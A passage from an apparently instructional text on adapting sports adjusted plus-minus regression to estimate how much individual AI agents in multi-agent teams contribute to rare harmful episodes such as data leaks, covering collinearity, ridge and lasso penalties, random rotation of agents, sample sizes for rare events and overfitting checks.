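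When harm is rare, the odds almost equal the harm rate, so an odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles the rate. The number of extra harmful episodes then depends on the partner. Replacing R with A raises the rate from 4 to 8 per 100 if the partner is another R, but only from 2 to about 4 if the partner is C. To estimate an agent's contribution per 100 episodes from a logistic model, the analyst predicts the harm rate for each of the agent's episodes twice, once with the agent and once with the replacement, and averages the differences. For A this again gives +4, because its partners so far have been B and R.

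The two forms fit the four lineups equally well but give different predictions for A+C, a lineup that has never run. The linear form predicts 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 harmful episodes per 100, and the logistic form predicts about 4. The better choice depends on how the agents work together. If two coders write separate parts of a feature and either can introduce a leak, their harm rates roughly add, which favours the linear form.

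A reviewer who catches a share of the coder's leaks multiplies the coder's rate instead. In the earlier coder-and-reviewer example, the rate was 6 per 100, and it fell to 4 with a better coder, 3 with a better reviewer, and 2 with both. From the first three rates, the linear form would predict 1 for the team with both, and the logistic form would predict 1.98.

Gramacy and colleagues, who used the logistic form for hockey, questioned the standard errors in Macdonald's linear model. Those standard errors rely on roughly bell-shaped errors, but very few of his shifts had a goal. The same doubt applies to a linear model of rare harm, especially for agents with few harmful episodes. The logistic form also works poorly for such agents. If an agent has no harmful episodes, its estimated odds ratio is zero and the usual standard error is useless.

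### What the method found in basketball

Plus-minus ratings go back at least to the 1950s, according to a review by Hvattum (2019). *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* (Rosenbaum, 2004) made the adjusted version widely known. Jeff Sagarin and Wayne Winston had already built a similar system, and the Dallas Mavericks were reportedly paying more than $100,000 a year for it.

Rosenbaum's data covered two seasons, with more than 60,000 stints a year. The outcome was the difference in points per 100 possessions. He estimated separate effects for the 420 players with at least 250 minutes over the two seasons and pooled everyone else into one reference group. He then shifted all the ratings so that the average player had a rating of zero.

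Kevin Garnett ranked first, at 19.3 points per 100 possessions better than an average player. Several other stars made the top 20, but so did nine players Rosenbaum had not expected. Six of those nine had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points, so their 95% intervals extended 8 to 12 points either side of the estimate. He thought chance could explain most of their high ratings. He called the ratings overall quite noisy and then blended them with conventional game statistics.

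*Lecture 4* repeats the exercise with the 2024–25 season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander led the league in raw plus-minus with +888, and three of his teammates were also in the top ten, including Luguentz Dort in second with +561. After adjustment, Dort was worth only 1.9 points per 100 possessions more than a player from the reference group. All three teammates and Gilgeous-Alexander himself dropped out of the top ten. Some little-known players took their places, including Mouhamed Gueye in second. The adjustment removed much of the advantage of having good teammates, but it also made the estimates noisier.

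In 2006–07 the rookie Rajon Rondo had a rating of +5.59 with a standard error of 3.12, which put him 1.79 standard errors above average. Ilardi concludes that there was about a 96% probability that Rondo was better than average. That seems too confident for a player picked out because his rating was surprisingly high. Among 400 exactly average players, about 15 would come out at least 1.79 standard errors above average by chance. An operator who screens dozens of agents and investigates the one with the worst estimate should likewise expect chance to have exaggerated that estimate.

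### Agents with few episodes

If the analyst deletes an agent's indicator because the agent has appeared too few times to give a useful estimate, but keeps its episodes, the regression treats that agent as another copy of R. Any extra harm it causes then shifts the estimates for the agents it usually works with.

Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Dummy RAPM*, tested a remedy on 16 basketball seasons. They removed the indicators for players who averaged less than about ten minutes per appearance, and added a count of how many such players each side had on the court. Their models used ridge regression, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero. With the counts, the typical error in predicting a game's final margin fell from 12.897 to 12.856 points, and predictions improved in 13 of the 16 seasons. Removing the indicators without adding the counts made predictions slightly worse than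 keeping all the indicators. The gain is tiny, and better predictions of game margins do not prove that the individual ratings improved, but the counts take almost no effort to add.

An operator can do the same by giving all its rarely used agents one shared indicator, but should keep R out of that group because R's effect defines zero. A shared indicator assumes that these agents are equally harmful, and *Lecture 4* calls the same assumption about rarely used basketball players unrealistic. That assumption is still safer than assuming that they are all exactly as harmful as R.

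### What the estimates assume

The regression assumes that agents' effects add up, either in harm rates or in log odds. Macdonald left out what he calls chemistry between teammates, partly because including it would have made the results harder to interpret. The four-lineup example is too small to test this assumption, because four unknowns can fit any four rates exactly. B's estimate of 0 comes from comparing B with R when each worked with A. If B leaked data only when it worked with C, these records would not show it.

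Agents also have to stay the same throughout the period. Gramacy and colleagues treated each hockey player's ability as constant over four seasons, because a longer period includes more changes of lineup. A fixed version of a model may well be more stable than a player's ability, but an agent can change if it stores memories between episodes or if its supplier updates it without notice. When the operator knows of a change, the new version should get its own indicator, even though this leaves fewer episodes for each estimate. Conditions can also change, and an indicator for each month allows for that. Without one, if attackers find a new trick in June, agents introduced in July will look worse than those retired in May.

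The standard errors assume that episodes are independent. If all 32 leaks by A+B came from one faulty template that the two agents kept reusing, the operator has seen one fault, not 32. The analyst can account for this by grouping episodes that share a template or codebase when calculating the standard errors.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the records include every reason for choosing a lineup. Watts and colleagues describe their estimates for rarely used players as associations, because injuries, opponents and the state of the game affect when coaches send those players on. An engineer who gives B the features that look risky creates the same problem. If the engineer records that judgement before the run, the analyst can control for it in the regression. If the engineer does not record it, B's coefficient will include the risk of the features, and collecting more episodes under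 the same policy will not remove it.

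## When agents nearly always work together

A regression can separate two agents' contributions only if the agents sometimes work apart. Suppose agents A and B have only ever worked with each other, and their team leaks data in 8 of every 100 episodes. A team of two replacement agents, R+R, leaks data in 4. If *a* and *b* are the leaks per 100 episodes that A and B each add compared with R, we can infer only that *a + b* = 4. Either agent might add all 4, or A might add 6 while B prevents 2. All these splits predict the same leak rates for both teams, so more episodes with the same teams would never show which split is right.

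Statisticians call this overlap *collinearity*. The only limit on the split is that harm rates cannot be negative. If the agents' effects are additive, A+R would have a harm rate of 4 + *a* and B+R a rate of 4 + *b*, so *a* must lie between −4 and +8. Replacing one R with A could therefore do anything from stopping the leaks altogether to tripling them.

An orchestrator, the lead agent that assigns work to the others, usually takes part in every episode. Its indicator is then always 1, just like the intercept's column, so the regression cannot separate its contribution from the harm rate of the rest of the team.

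Many statistics packages drop one of two identical columns and continue the analysis. If the package drops B's column, it assigns the whole +4 to A, and an operator who overlooks the warning may withdraw the wrong agent.

### When the overlap is only partial

More often, two agents work apart in a few episodes. The regression then gives an answer, but an imprecise one. The *variance inflation factor* measures the loss:

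*variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)*

*R²* is the share of the variation in one agent's indicator that the other agents' indicators predict. The factor multiplies the variance of the agent's estimate, so its square root multiplies the standard error. With only two agents, *R²* is the squared correlation between their indicators. A correlation of 0.9 gives 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3, so the standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be if the indicators were uncorrelated. The table shows this effect for two agents that each take part in half of all episodes.

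| Correlation | Episodes per 1,000 with only one of the two | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | no estimate |

Checking only pairwise correlations can understate the problem. In the four-lineup example, B's correlation with A is 0.6, which on its own would give a factor of 1.6. But A and C together predict 68% of the variation in B's indicator, so B's factor is 3.1.

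With partial overlap, the records measure the pair's total fairly well, so an overestimate for one agent comes with an underestimate for the other. *HDS6 penalized regression*, a set of university course notes, describes how a large positive coefficient can cancel a similarly large negative one.

Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, found what looks like a case of this in hockey. Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time (when the other team is a player short) with his teammate Nicklas Lidstrom. Ordinary regression put Lidstrom's attacking contribution near 4 goals per 60 minutes, which is implausibly high, and Datsyuk's below zero, although Datsyuk was one of the best forwards in the league. A hockey analyst can tell that these figures are wrong because the players' reputations are well known, but an operator with two unfamiliar agents has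 no reputations to check the estimates against.

### Finding the agents that cannot be separated

The simplest check is to count how often each pair of agents has worked together. Cauchois (2019) notes in *Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus* that multiplying the transpose of the lineup table by the table itself (*XᵀX*) gives these counts. The diagonal entries are each agent's total episodes, and the off-diagonal entries are the number of episodes each pair shared. If A and B each took part in 300 episodes and shared all 300, neither has worked without the other.

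Counting how often pairs of agents work together misses some larger groups whose effects can't be fully separated. Suppose a coder always sends its work to one of two reviewers, and the reviewers work only with that coder. No two of these agents have identical records, but the coder's indicator always equals the sum of the reviewers' indicators. The regression can compare the two reviewers with each other, but it cannot separate the coder's effect from whatever the reviewers have in common.

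Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, gives a test that finds every such case. An agent's effect can be estimated if the analyst can add and subtract lineups, with suitable weights, until only that agent is left. Subtracting R+R from A+R leaves A, for example, because R counts as zero. In matrix form, the condition for agent *i* is:

*(I − X⁺X)eᵢ = 0*

*X* is the table of indicators including the intercept, *X⁺* is its pseudo-inverse (a standard function in statistics software), *I* is the identity matrix, and *eᵢ* is a column with 1 for agent *i* and 0 everywhere else. If A and B have always worked together, the result for A has ½ in A's position and −½ in B's. The non-zero entries show which agents A is tied to.

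Bonhomme applied the test to 6,509 economists and their journal articles and had to leave out only 30 economists, partly because three-quarters of the articles had a single author. AI agents in a team seldom do the whole job alone, so an operator should expect many more of them to fail the test.

### What ridge regression and lasso do with the pair

Ridge regression always gives an answer, even when two agents have never been apart. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the usual squared error. For A and B it chooses *k*, *a* and *b* to minimise:

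*Σ(y − k − ax₁ − bx₂)² + λ(a² + b²)*

The sum runs over all episodes, *x₁* and *x₂* are the indicators for A and B, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If the two indicators are always equal, the squared error depends only on the total *a + b*, so the penalty alone determines the split. The penalty can be rewritten:

*a² + b² = ½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)²*

For a given total, this is smallest when *a* and *b* are equal. Before shrinkage, ridge regression therefore gives A and B +2 each, even if B is harmless. With 300 episodes of each lineup and *λ* = 100, shrinkage then lowers the total from 4 to 4 × 300 / (300 + 100) = 3, or 1.5 for each agent.

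Lasso, a related method, penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares. The table compares the two penalties, leaving out the common factor *λ*.

| Split between A and B | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +4 and 0 | 16 | 4 |
| +2 and +2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 and +4 | 16 | 4 |
| +6 and −2 | 40 | 8 |

The lasso penalty is the same for every split in which neither agent has a negative share, so the result depends on the software's search method. According to *An Introduction to glmnet*, the guide to a widely used package, lasso tends to pick one of several correlated predictors and discard the others. The package updates one coefficient at a time, so it will generally assign the whole effect to the first of two identical columns. Swapping the order of the columns could then move all the blame from A to B.

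Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, prefer ridge regression for this reason. Football teams make few substitutions, and two central defenders may play almost every minute of a season together. Kharrat and his co-authors call it "intuitively correct" to say that such a pair contribute equally, but the match records contain no evidence for that. The equal division comes from ridge regression, and adjusted plus-minus was meant to replace equal division.

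Dividing the harm equally between A and B does little damage while they stay together, but it can mislead an operator who wants to replace one of them. If B is harmless, replacing it would leave the harm rate at 8 per 100, although its +2 rating suggests a drop to 6. Replacing A would lower the rate to 4, a drop twice as large as A's rating suggests.

The usual checks do not reveal this mistake. Analysts often choose *λ* by testing how well the model predicts held-out episodes. If A and B are also together in those episodes, every way of splitting their combined effect between them predicts equally well. Macdonald found that ridge estimates were generally more consistent from season to season than ordinary ones, but a pair that never separated would also get equal ratings every season. He set *λ* high enough to bring the variance inflation factors below 10. A larger penalty makes the estimates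 steadier but adds no information about which agent is responsible.

Margins of error can be just as misleading. With 10,000 episodes each of A+B and R+R, repeatedly resampling the records and refitting a lightly penalised ridge regression would produce a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 for B's contribution. If B is harmless, its true contribution is 0, which this narrow interval excludes.

Refitting the model with several values of the penalty *λ* helps when agents have worked apart at least occasionally. Cauchois warns that players' rankings can change with the penalty, and Macdonald found many drastic changes. If two agents change places, their order depends at least as much on the penalty as on the records. Two agents with identical records stay tied at every value of *λ*, so the evaluator has to find them in the lineup table first.

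Ridge regression is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any outcomes, that each contribution is probably close to zero. An operator with other evidence could start from a different assumption. If tests suggested that A adds 3 and B adds nothing, pulling the estimates towards those values would split the total into +3.5 and +0.5. This split may well be a better guess, but it would come from the tests, not the team's record.

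### Why AI agents overlap so much

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams whose agents have specialised roles in an explicit workflow. If the workflow always calls the same planner, coder and reviewer, every episode has the same lineup, unlike in sports, where injuries, fatigue and substitutions regularly change it. The records then show the team's harm rate but not each agent's contribution to it.

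Releasing updates together causes a similar problem. Suppose new versions of all three agents go live on the same Monday and the harm rate falls from 8 to 5 per 100. The new versions have only worked with one another, so the drop could come from any of them, and one may even be more harmful than the version it replaced. The drop could also come from something else that changed that week, such as the mix of tasks.

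Agents that run on the same base model may make correlated mistakes even when their indicators vary independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

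If B and its replacement share a flaw because they use the same base model, that flaw will raise the intercept, not B's estimated contribution. The operator can look for such a flaw by including an agent built on a different base model in some lineups.

Models from different companies do not necessarily fail independently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much structure 38 models shared in their answers to open-ended questions. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086, which is still above chance. The study covered models answering questions without tools, but a similar comparison could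 help an operator choose which model to bring in.

### Rotating agents at random

The direct remedy is to separate the agents on purpose. Before each episode, the operator's software can choose at random between A and R for one place in the team and between B and R for the other. Over 600 episodes, this gives about 150 episodes for each of the teams A+B, A+R, B+R and R+R.

B's estimated contribution is then the average of two comparisons, A+B with A+R and B+R with R+R. If B is harmless and A adds 4, the four harm rates are 8, 8, 4 and 4 per 100, and the standard error is:

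*½ × √((2 × 0.08 × 0.92 + 2 × 0.04 × 0.96) / 150) = 0.019, or 1.9 per 100*

In the four-lineup records, 400 of the 600 episodes involving A, B or both used A+B, and the standard error of B's estimated contribution was 3.0. Spreading 600 episodes equally across the lineups cuts that error to 1.9, because every episode then helps to compare B with R. The same episodes also give an equally precise estimate of A's contribution.

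An operator who cannot use equal shares can still reduce variance a lot by rotating the agents occasionally. In the earlier table, increasing the number of episodes with only one of the two agents from 5 to 50 per 1,000 cuts the variance inflation factor from 50 to 5.3.

The rotation should be random because engineers tend to have reasons for changing a lineup, such as how risky a feature looks. If they withdraw an agent after a run of bad episodes, some of that run was probably bad luck, so the replacement will seem to have improved the results. A random draw depends on neither the feature nor the agent's recent record.

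Economists have tried the same approach with people. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, first tested participants alone on three kinds of problem, then randomly assigned each person to several three-person teams, usually four. They used the solo scores to predict each team's result and looked for people whose teams kept beating the prediction. They needed several teams per person to distinguish a good team member from a group that happened to work well together.

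Weidmann and Deming analyzed 255 people and 343 teams. Someone one standard deviation above average as a team player raised the team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same advantage in individual skill. Each person worked in at most four teams, so individual ratings were still noisy, and the researchers focused on how much people differed overall. An operator can put an AI agent into hundreds of lineups, which should make its rating less noisy.

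They balanced each team by drawing one member from each of three skill levels, and they tried to avoid putting the same people together twice. An operator of AI teams can similarly balance the random draws within each type of task and limit how often the same agents work together.

Rotation also works for an orchestrator if the operator has a second one. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) used repeated random assignment to measure how much managers contribute to their teams. Swapping one orchestrator for another reveals only the difference between them, but the operator needs only that difference, since it measures an orchestrator's contribution relative to a replacement.

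Rotating agents can itself cause harm. If B prevents 3 harmful episodes per 100, replacing it in 300 episodes leads to about nine more harmful episodes. The operator can avoid most of the damage by rotating agents in a test environment, or by holding finished features for inspection before release. Some agents will also need adjustments before they can work with a new partner, such as a reviewer that expects plans in one planner's format. An adjusted agent counts as a new agent, so the operator should make the changes before the rotation starts.

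### A comparison with workers and firms

Labour economists face a similar problem. A firm's wages may be high because it pays generously or because its workers would earn well anywhere. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain the standard method, which models the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker effect and a firm effect. If a worker moves to another firm and earns less, the drop is evidence about the firms, because the worker is the same.

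Job changes serve the same purpose as changes in a team's lineup. If nobody ever joins or leaves a firm, its effect cannot be separated from its workers' effects. Two firms that have never exchanged workers can still be compared if both have exchanged workers with a third. For AI teams, such indirect links are not always enough. If agents A and B always appear together, their separate effects remain unknown, even if each has worked with a dozen other agents.

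When few workers move between firms, the estimates suffer from *limited-mobility bias*. Each firm's estimate contains a large random error, which makes firms look more different than they are. The errors also hide any tendency for high earners to work at high-paying firms, because an overestimate for a firm usually comes with underestimates for its workers. In data from five countries, differences between firms seemed to explain 12% to 24% of the variation in wages, and 5% to 17% once the bias was corrected. The estimated link between high earners and high-paying firms was negative in three of the five countries before the correction and positive in all five after it.

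Bonhomme found the same bias in the study of economists, where the outcome belongs to a team, as with AI agents. Uncorrected estimates overstated the differences between authors by about a third for articles with one author and by about 90% for articles with three. An operator whose agents rarely change partners should likewise expect estimated contributions to vary more than the true ones.

In their wage guide, Bonhomme and his colleagues recommend removing some of the job changes at random, repeating the estimate, and seeing how far it moves. An operator of AI teams can do the same by randomly deleting some of the episodes in which usual partners worked apart. If the spread of the estimated contributions grows, the original estimate of the spread was probably inflated too.

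*Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) argues that a well-implemented mixed-effects model avoids limited-mobility bias. The model treats the individual effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls noisy estimates towards its centre, much as ridge regression does. This can correct the estimated overall spread of the effects, but the model still cannot separate two agents that have always worked together, and it will give both the same estimate if it has no other information about them.

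### When rotation is impossible

Sometimes the operator cannot separate two agents, for example because a supplier sells them as one product. The operator should then give the pair a single indicator and report one estimate. With 300 episodes each of A+B and R+R, the pair adds an estimated 4 harmful episodes per 100 compared with two replacements, with a standard error of 1.9. The report should leave out separate figures for A and B, even if the software prints them, because readers will mistake them for measurements.

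The estimate for the pair is enough to decide whether to replace both agents, but not whether replacing only one would be safer or cheaper. It stops applying once either agent changes. It also requires some episodes in which replacements did the pair's work. If A and B have taken part in every episode, the operator can report only the whole team's harm rate.

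## How many episodes are needed when harm is rare

Rotating agents at random separates their effects, but the operator still needs enough harmful episodes to compare the agents. Teams in the earlier examples leaked data in up to 15 of every 100 episodes. Few operators would keep such a team running, so the rates they have to compare are often 1 in 100 or much lower.

To plan a comparison, the operator first picks the smallest difference worth detecting, such as a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2%. It then picks a *significance level*, the chance of a false alarm when the agent makes no difference, and the *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart and chest surgeons, gives a standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

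*n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the harm rate with the replacement, *p₂* is the rate with the agent, and *p̄* is the average of the two. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% level, which allows for the agent being either more or less harmful than the replacement. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this gives:

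*(1.96 × 0.1719 + 0.84 × 0.1718)² / 0.01² ≈ 2,300*

The operator therefore needs about 2,300 episodes with the agent and as many with the replacement. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Harm rate with replacement | Harm rate with agent | Episodes in each group | Expected harmful episodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 770 | 31 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 | 194 |
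| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 71 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 71 |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm takes about 70 harmful episodes, however rare the harm is. If harm is ten times rarer, collecting that many takes ten times as many episodes. An operator running 100 episodes a day could detect a rise from 1% to 2% in about seven weeks. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take more than 15 months, and by then the operator would probably have replaced the model.

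Small differences also take many episodes to detect. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents' benchmark scores, where detecting an improvement of two percentage points took about nine runs per agent and detecting an improvement of one point took 36.

These figures assume that the agent's presence is uncorrelated with that of its teammates. *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression* (Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen, 1998) shows that analysts can account for such a correlation by multiplying the sample size by the variance inflation factor. If the agent's presence has a 0.9 correlation with a teammate's, the factor is 5.3, and the number of episodes needed in each group rises from 2,300 to about 12,200.

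The total also rises when the groups of episodes with and without the agent are unequal in size. With equal groups, detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2% takes about 4,600 episodes in total. Hsieh and colleagues' formula gives about 11,300 if the agent is present in a tenth of the episodes, and about 14,000 if it is present in nine-tenths.

### Testing many agents at once

An operator who tests 50 agents at the 5% level should expect 2.5 false alarms even if none of them differs from its replacement. About half of these would wrongly mark an agent as more harmful. If the 50 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%.

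When power is low, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose 5 of the 50 agents each double the harm rate from 1% to 2%. With 2,300 episodes in each group, the tests would find about four of them and wrongly mark about one of the other 45 as more harmful. With only 370 episodes in each group, power falls to about 20%. The tests would then find about one of the five and still wrongly mark about one harmless agent, so about half of the alarms would be false.

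One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 agents the level becomes 0.1%, and the comparison needs about 5,000 episodes in each group instead of 2,300. Testing every agent at the original level and then retesting only the flagged agents on new episodes often takes fewer episodes. If none of the 50 agents differs from its replacement, about 0.1 agents on average will be flagged in both rounds.

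### Agents with no harmful episodes

Many agents will have no harmful episodes. If the true harm rate of an agent's teams is *p*, the chance that *n* independent episodes are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% limit on the harm rate of roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 1% after 300 harmless episodes and about 0.1% after 3,000.

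*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also advises them to ask how thoroughly each study's investigators looked for harm. Similarly, a record of 3,000 episodes without a known leak is weak evidence that leaks are rare if nobody inspected the finished features.

The limit applies to the harm rate of the agent's teams, not to the agent's contribution. If the replacement's teams have a known harm rate of 0.5%, an agent with 300 harmless episodes could be causing anywhere from 0.5 fewer to 0.5 more harmful episodes per 100 than the replacement would. An agent as harmful as the replacement would have a 22% chance of completing 300 episodes without harm.

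People can easily mistake a shortage of data for a finding. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers made tools fail at random at preset rates and observed how AI models reacted. They ran so few trials at the three lowest rates that no tool failed in any of the 90 test conditions. On a summary graph, the lack of failures would have looked identical to the collapse in the models' reactions that the researchers had predicted.

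Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change an evaluator's mind. In one example, a safety test of 520 prompts produces no harmful outputs. If the evaluator is unsure whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, this result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

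One harmful output in 520 can be evidence of a higher or a lower rate of harm, depending on which rates are compared. Between the two lower rates, it shifts the odds towards the higher one by a factor of about 1.5. Between the two higher rates, it favours the lower one, because a model with a rate of 1% would have produced about five harmful outputs. An operator who withdraws an agent after its first harmful episode should therefore check how many episodes the agent had completed.

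An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that using such limits in a decision to be cautious may backfire. A new coder with 50 harmless episodes has an upper limit of 6%. An operator who treated that as its harm rate would prefer an established coder with a rate of 2%. But if similar coders have averaged 1%, the operator could count that experience as 100 earlier episodes, one of them harmful. The estimate for the new coder is then one harmful episode in 150, or about 0.7%. The weight of 100 episodes is a judgement that the operator should disclose.

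### Overfitting and Sill's test

A regression with many agents and few harmful episodes will partly fit chance. It may rate an agent as dangerous because of two unlucky episodes, which will make its predictions for new episodes worse. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, gives the example of a new basketball player who makes 67% of his shots in his first five games. That figure fits the data perfectly, but he is unlikely to keep it up all season.

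Sill tested whether adjusted plus-minus could predict games left out of the regression. He set aside the games of March and April 2009 from three seasons of data, 2006–07 to 2008–09. The remaining games were roughly what a team would have had at the February trade deadline. He used them to choose the settings, including the ridge penalty, the weight of past seasons and the playing time below which players shared one rating.

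For each game set aside, he predicted the margin of each stint from the ratings of the players who were actually on the court, then added up the predictions to get a final margin. The ratings had to predict better than the simplest possible forecast, which was that the home team would win every game by the average of 3.61 points.

| Method | Seasons of data | Typical error in the final margin (points) | Variation explained |
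|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin for every game | none | 12.58 | 0% |
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 12.76 | less than 0% |
| Ordinary regression | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge regression | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ordinary regression did worse than ignoring the players. It improved with three seasons, but ridge regression did better with only one. The ridge penalty amounted to assuming in advance that about 95% of players were within six or seven points of average. It changed some ratings drastically, moving Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th.

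Basketball analysts had mostly blamed collinearity for strange ratings, but Sill thought overfitting was the more general problem. If he is right, rotating agents at random will not be enough when there are many agents and little harm. However, better predictions of games do not prove that Blake's new rating was correct.

An operator can run the same test by fitting the regression to episodes up to October, for example, and predicting those of November and December. The test is whether its predictions are more accurate than a constant harm rate. But Sill's measure of error works poorly when harm is rare, because it barely separates a perfect forecast from a constant one. If half the episodes have a true harm rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%, always predicting 1% gives a typical error of 0.0995, while predicting every rate perfectly gives 0.0994.

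A more useful check is to sort the held-out episodes by predicted risk and count the harmful ones in each half. With 2,000 held-out episodes, a perfect model would place about 15 harmful episodes in the riskier half and 5 in the safer half, while a model that had fitted only noise would place about 10 in each.

### What 18,154 hockey goals could show

Even a large set of rare events may reveal little about individuals. Gramacy and colleagues analyzed 18,154 hockey goals involving 1,467 players. Only about 27,000 of the more than one million possible pairs of players were ever on the ice together for a goal. Ordinary logistic regression ran for half an hour and produced numerical errors. Adding players to the model one at a time took hours and found only three with a significant effect.

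They therefore used a penalty similar to lasso's, which sets a player's effect to exactly zero unless the evidence for it is strong. They ran the model with and without team indicators, and only 90-odd players had a non-zero effect in either version. Pavel Datsyuk came out as the best player in the league by a wide margin. The goalkeeper Roberto Luongo, who ranked second on traditional plus-minus, had an estimated effect of zero, and so did Evgeni Malkin, one of the highest-paid players.

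The number of players with an estimated effect of zero depended on how strongly the model penalized non-zero effects. With a very weak penalty, 98% of players had a non-zero effect, and Michel Ouellet, who had played relatively little, ranked among the best in the league. With a stronger penalty, his estimated effect was zero. A zero therefore means that the goals did not clearly distinguish a player from the rest, which does not show that he was average. An operator should read a zero for an AI agent in the same way.

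Gramacy and colleagues could leave out the time without goals because of the question they asked. Their model takes each goal as given and estimates the probability *q* that the home team scored it:

*ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + (sum of the home players' effects) − (sum of the away players' effects)*

The term *α* accounts for the strength of the two teams. A player who doubled both teams' goals would have an effect of zero, because his team's share of the goals would not change.

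An operator could use this design to find out whether an agent's harmful episodes tend to be data leaks or outages, for example, but not whether the agent causes more harm.

### Pooling agents and using earlier estimates

The simplest way to reduce the data needed is to estimate one effect for a group of agents. Twenty agents with 100 episodes each are impossible to judge separately, but together they have 2,000 episodes, close to the 2,300 needed to detect a doubling of the harm rate from 1% to 2%. Watts and colleagues pooled basketball players with little playing time and found that having one of them on the court was associated with a result about 1.6 points worse per 100 possessions for home teams and 0.8 points worse for away teams. These group figures don't show how any individual player performed.

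A group's harm rate can look only slightly worse than normal even when one member is dangerous. If 19 of the 20 agents have a harm rate of 1% and the last has a rate of 10%, the expected rate for the group is 1.45%, although about ten of every 29 harmful episodes come from that one agent. The operator should count each member's harmful episodes before relying on the group's figure.

Another way is to start from an informed guess and correct it with data, as *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) does for basketball lineups. A professional team uses more than 600 lineups in a season, and the average one plays only about 17 possessions in attack and 17 in defence, so a single shot can change its scoring rate substantially. For example, a lineup that scores 13 points in ten possessions has a rate of 130 points per 100 possessions, but if one of its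 three-point shots had missed, the rate would have been 100.

Petridis and Pelechrinis first rated individual players on the 2022–23 season. They then rated the 2023–24 lineups with ridge regression, pulling each lineup's estimate towards the sum of its players' ratings instead of towards zero. Each week they predicted the outcomes of the next week's possessions. The method helped most for lineups with little data. Its error was about 5% smaller than a league-average forecast's for lineups that had never played, but the raw ratings did almost as well for lineups with several hundred possessions.

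The operator of an AI team can combine a prediction with observed results in the same way. Suppose the agents' separate contributions predict a harm rate of 2% for a new lineup, and the operator gives this prediction the weight of 200 episodes. The lineup then has three harmful episodes in its first 50, a raw rate of 6%. The combined estimate is (4 + 3) / (200 + 50) = 2.8%.

However, a wrong guess slows detection. If the new lineup's harm rate really is 6%, the estimate will take more than 200 episodes to pass 4%. Agents with no record need a starting guess too. Petridis and Pelechrinis gave players without a previous season a below-average rating of −1 in both attack and defence. A new version of an agent could start from its predecessor's estimate, but a fault introduced by the update would then take longer to detect.

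### Graded severity and near misses

An operator can also get more events to analyze by counting several kinds of harm together, such as leaks, outages and deleted files. Hickey and colleagues suggest combining outcomes this way when a medical study cannot recruit enough patients. However, the combined count may not show that an agent prevents outages but causes leaks.

Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule that also flags borderline cases raises the measured harm rate and so makes a test more informative. The result then describes borderline cases as well as serious ones.

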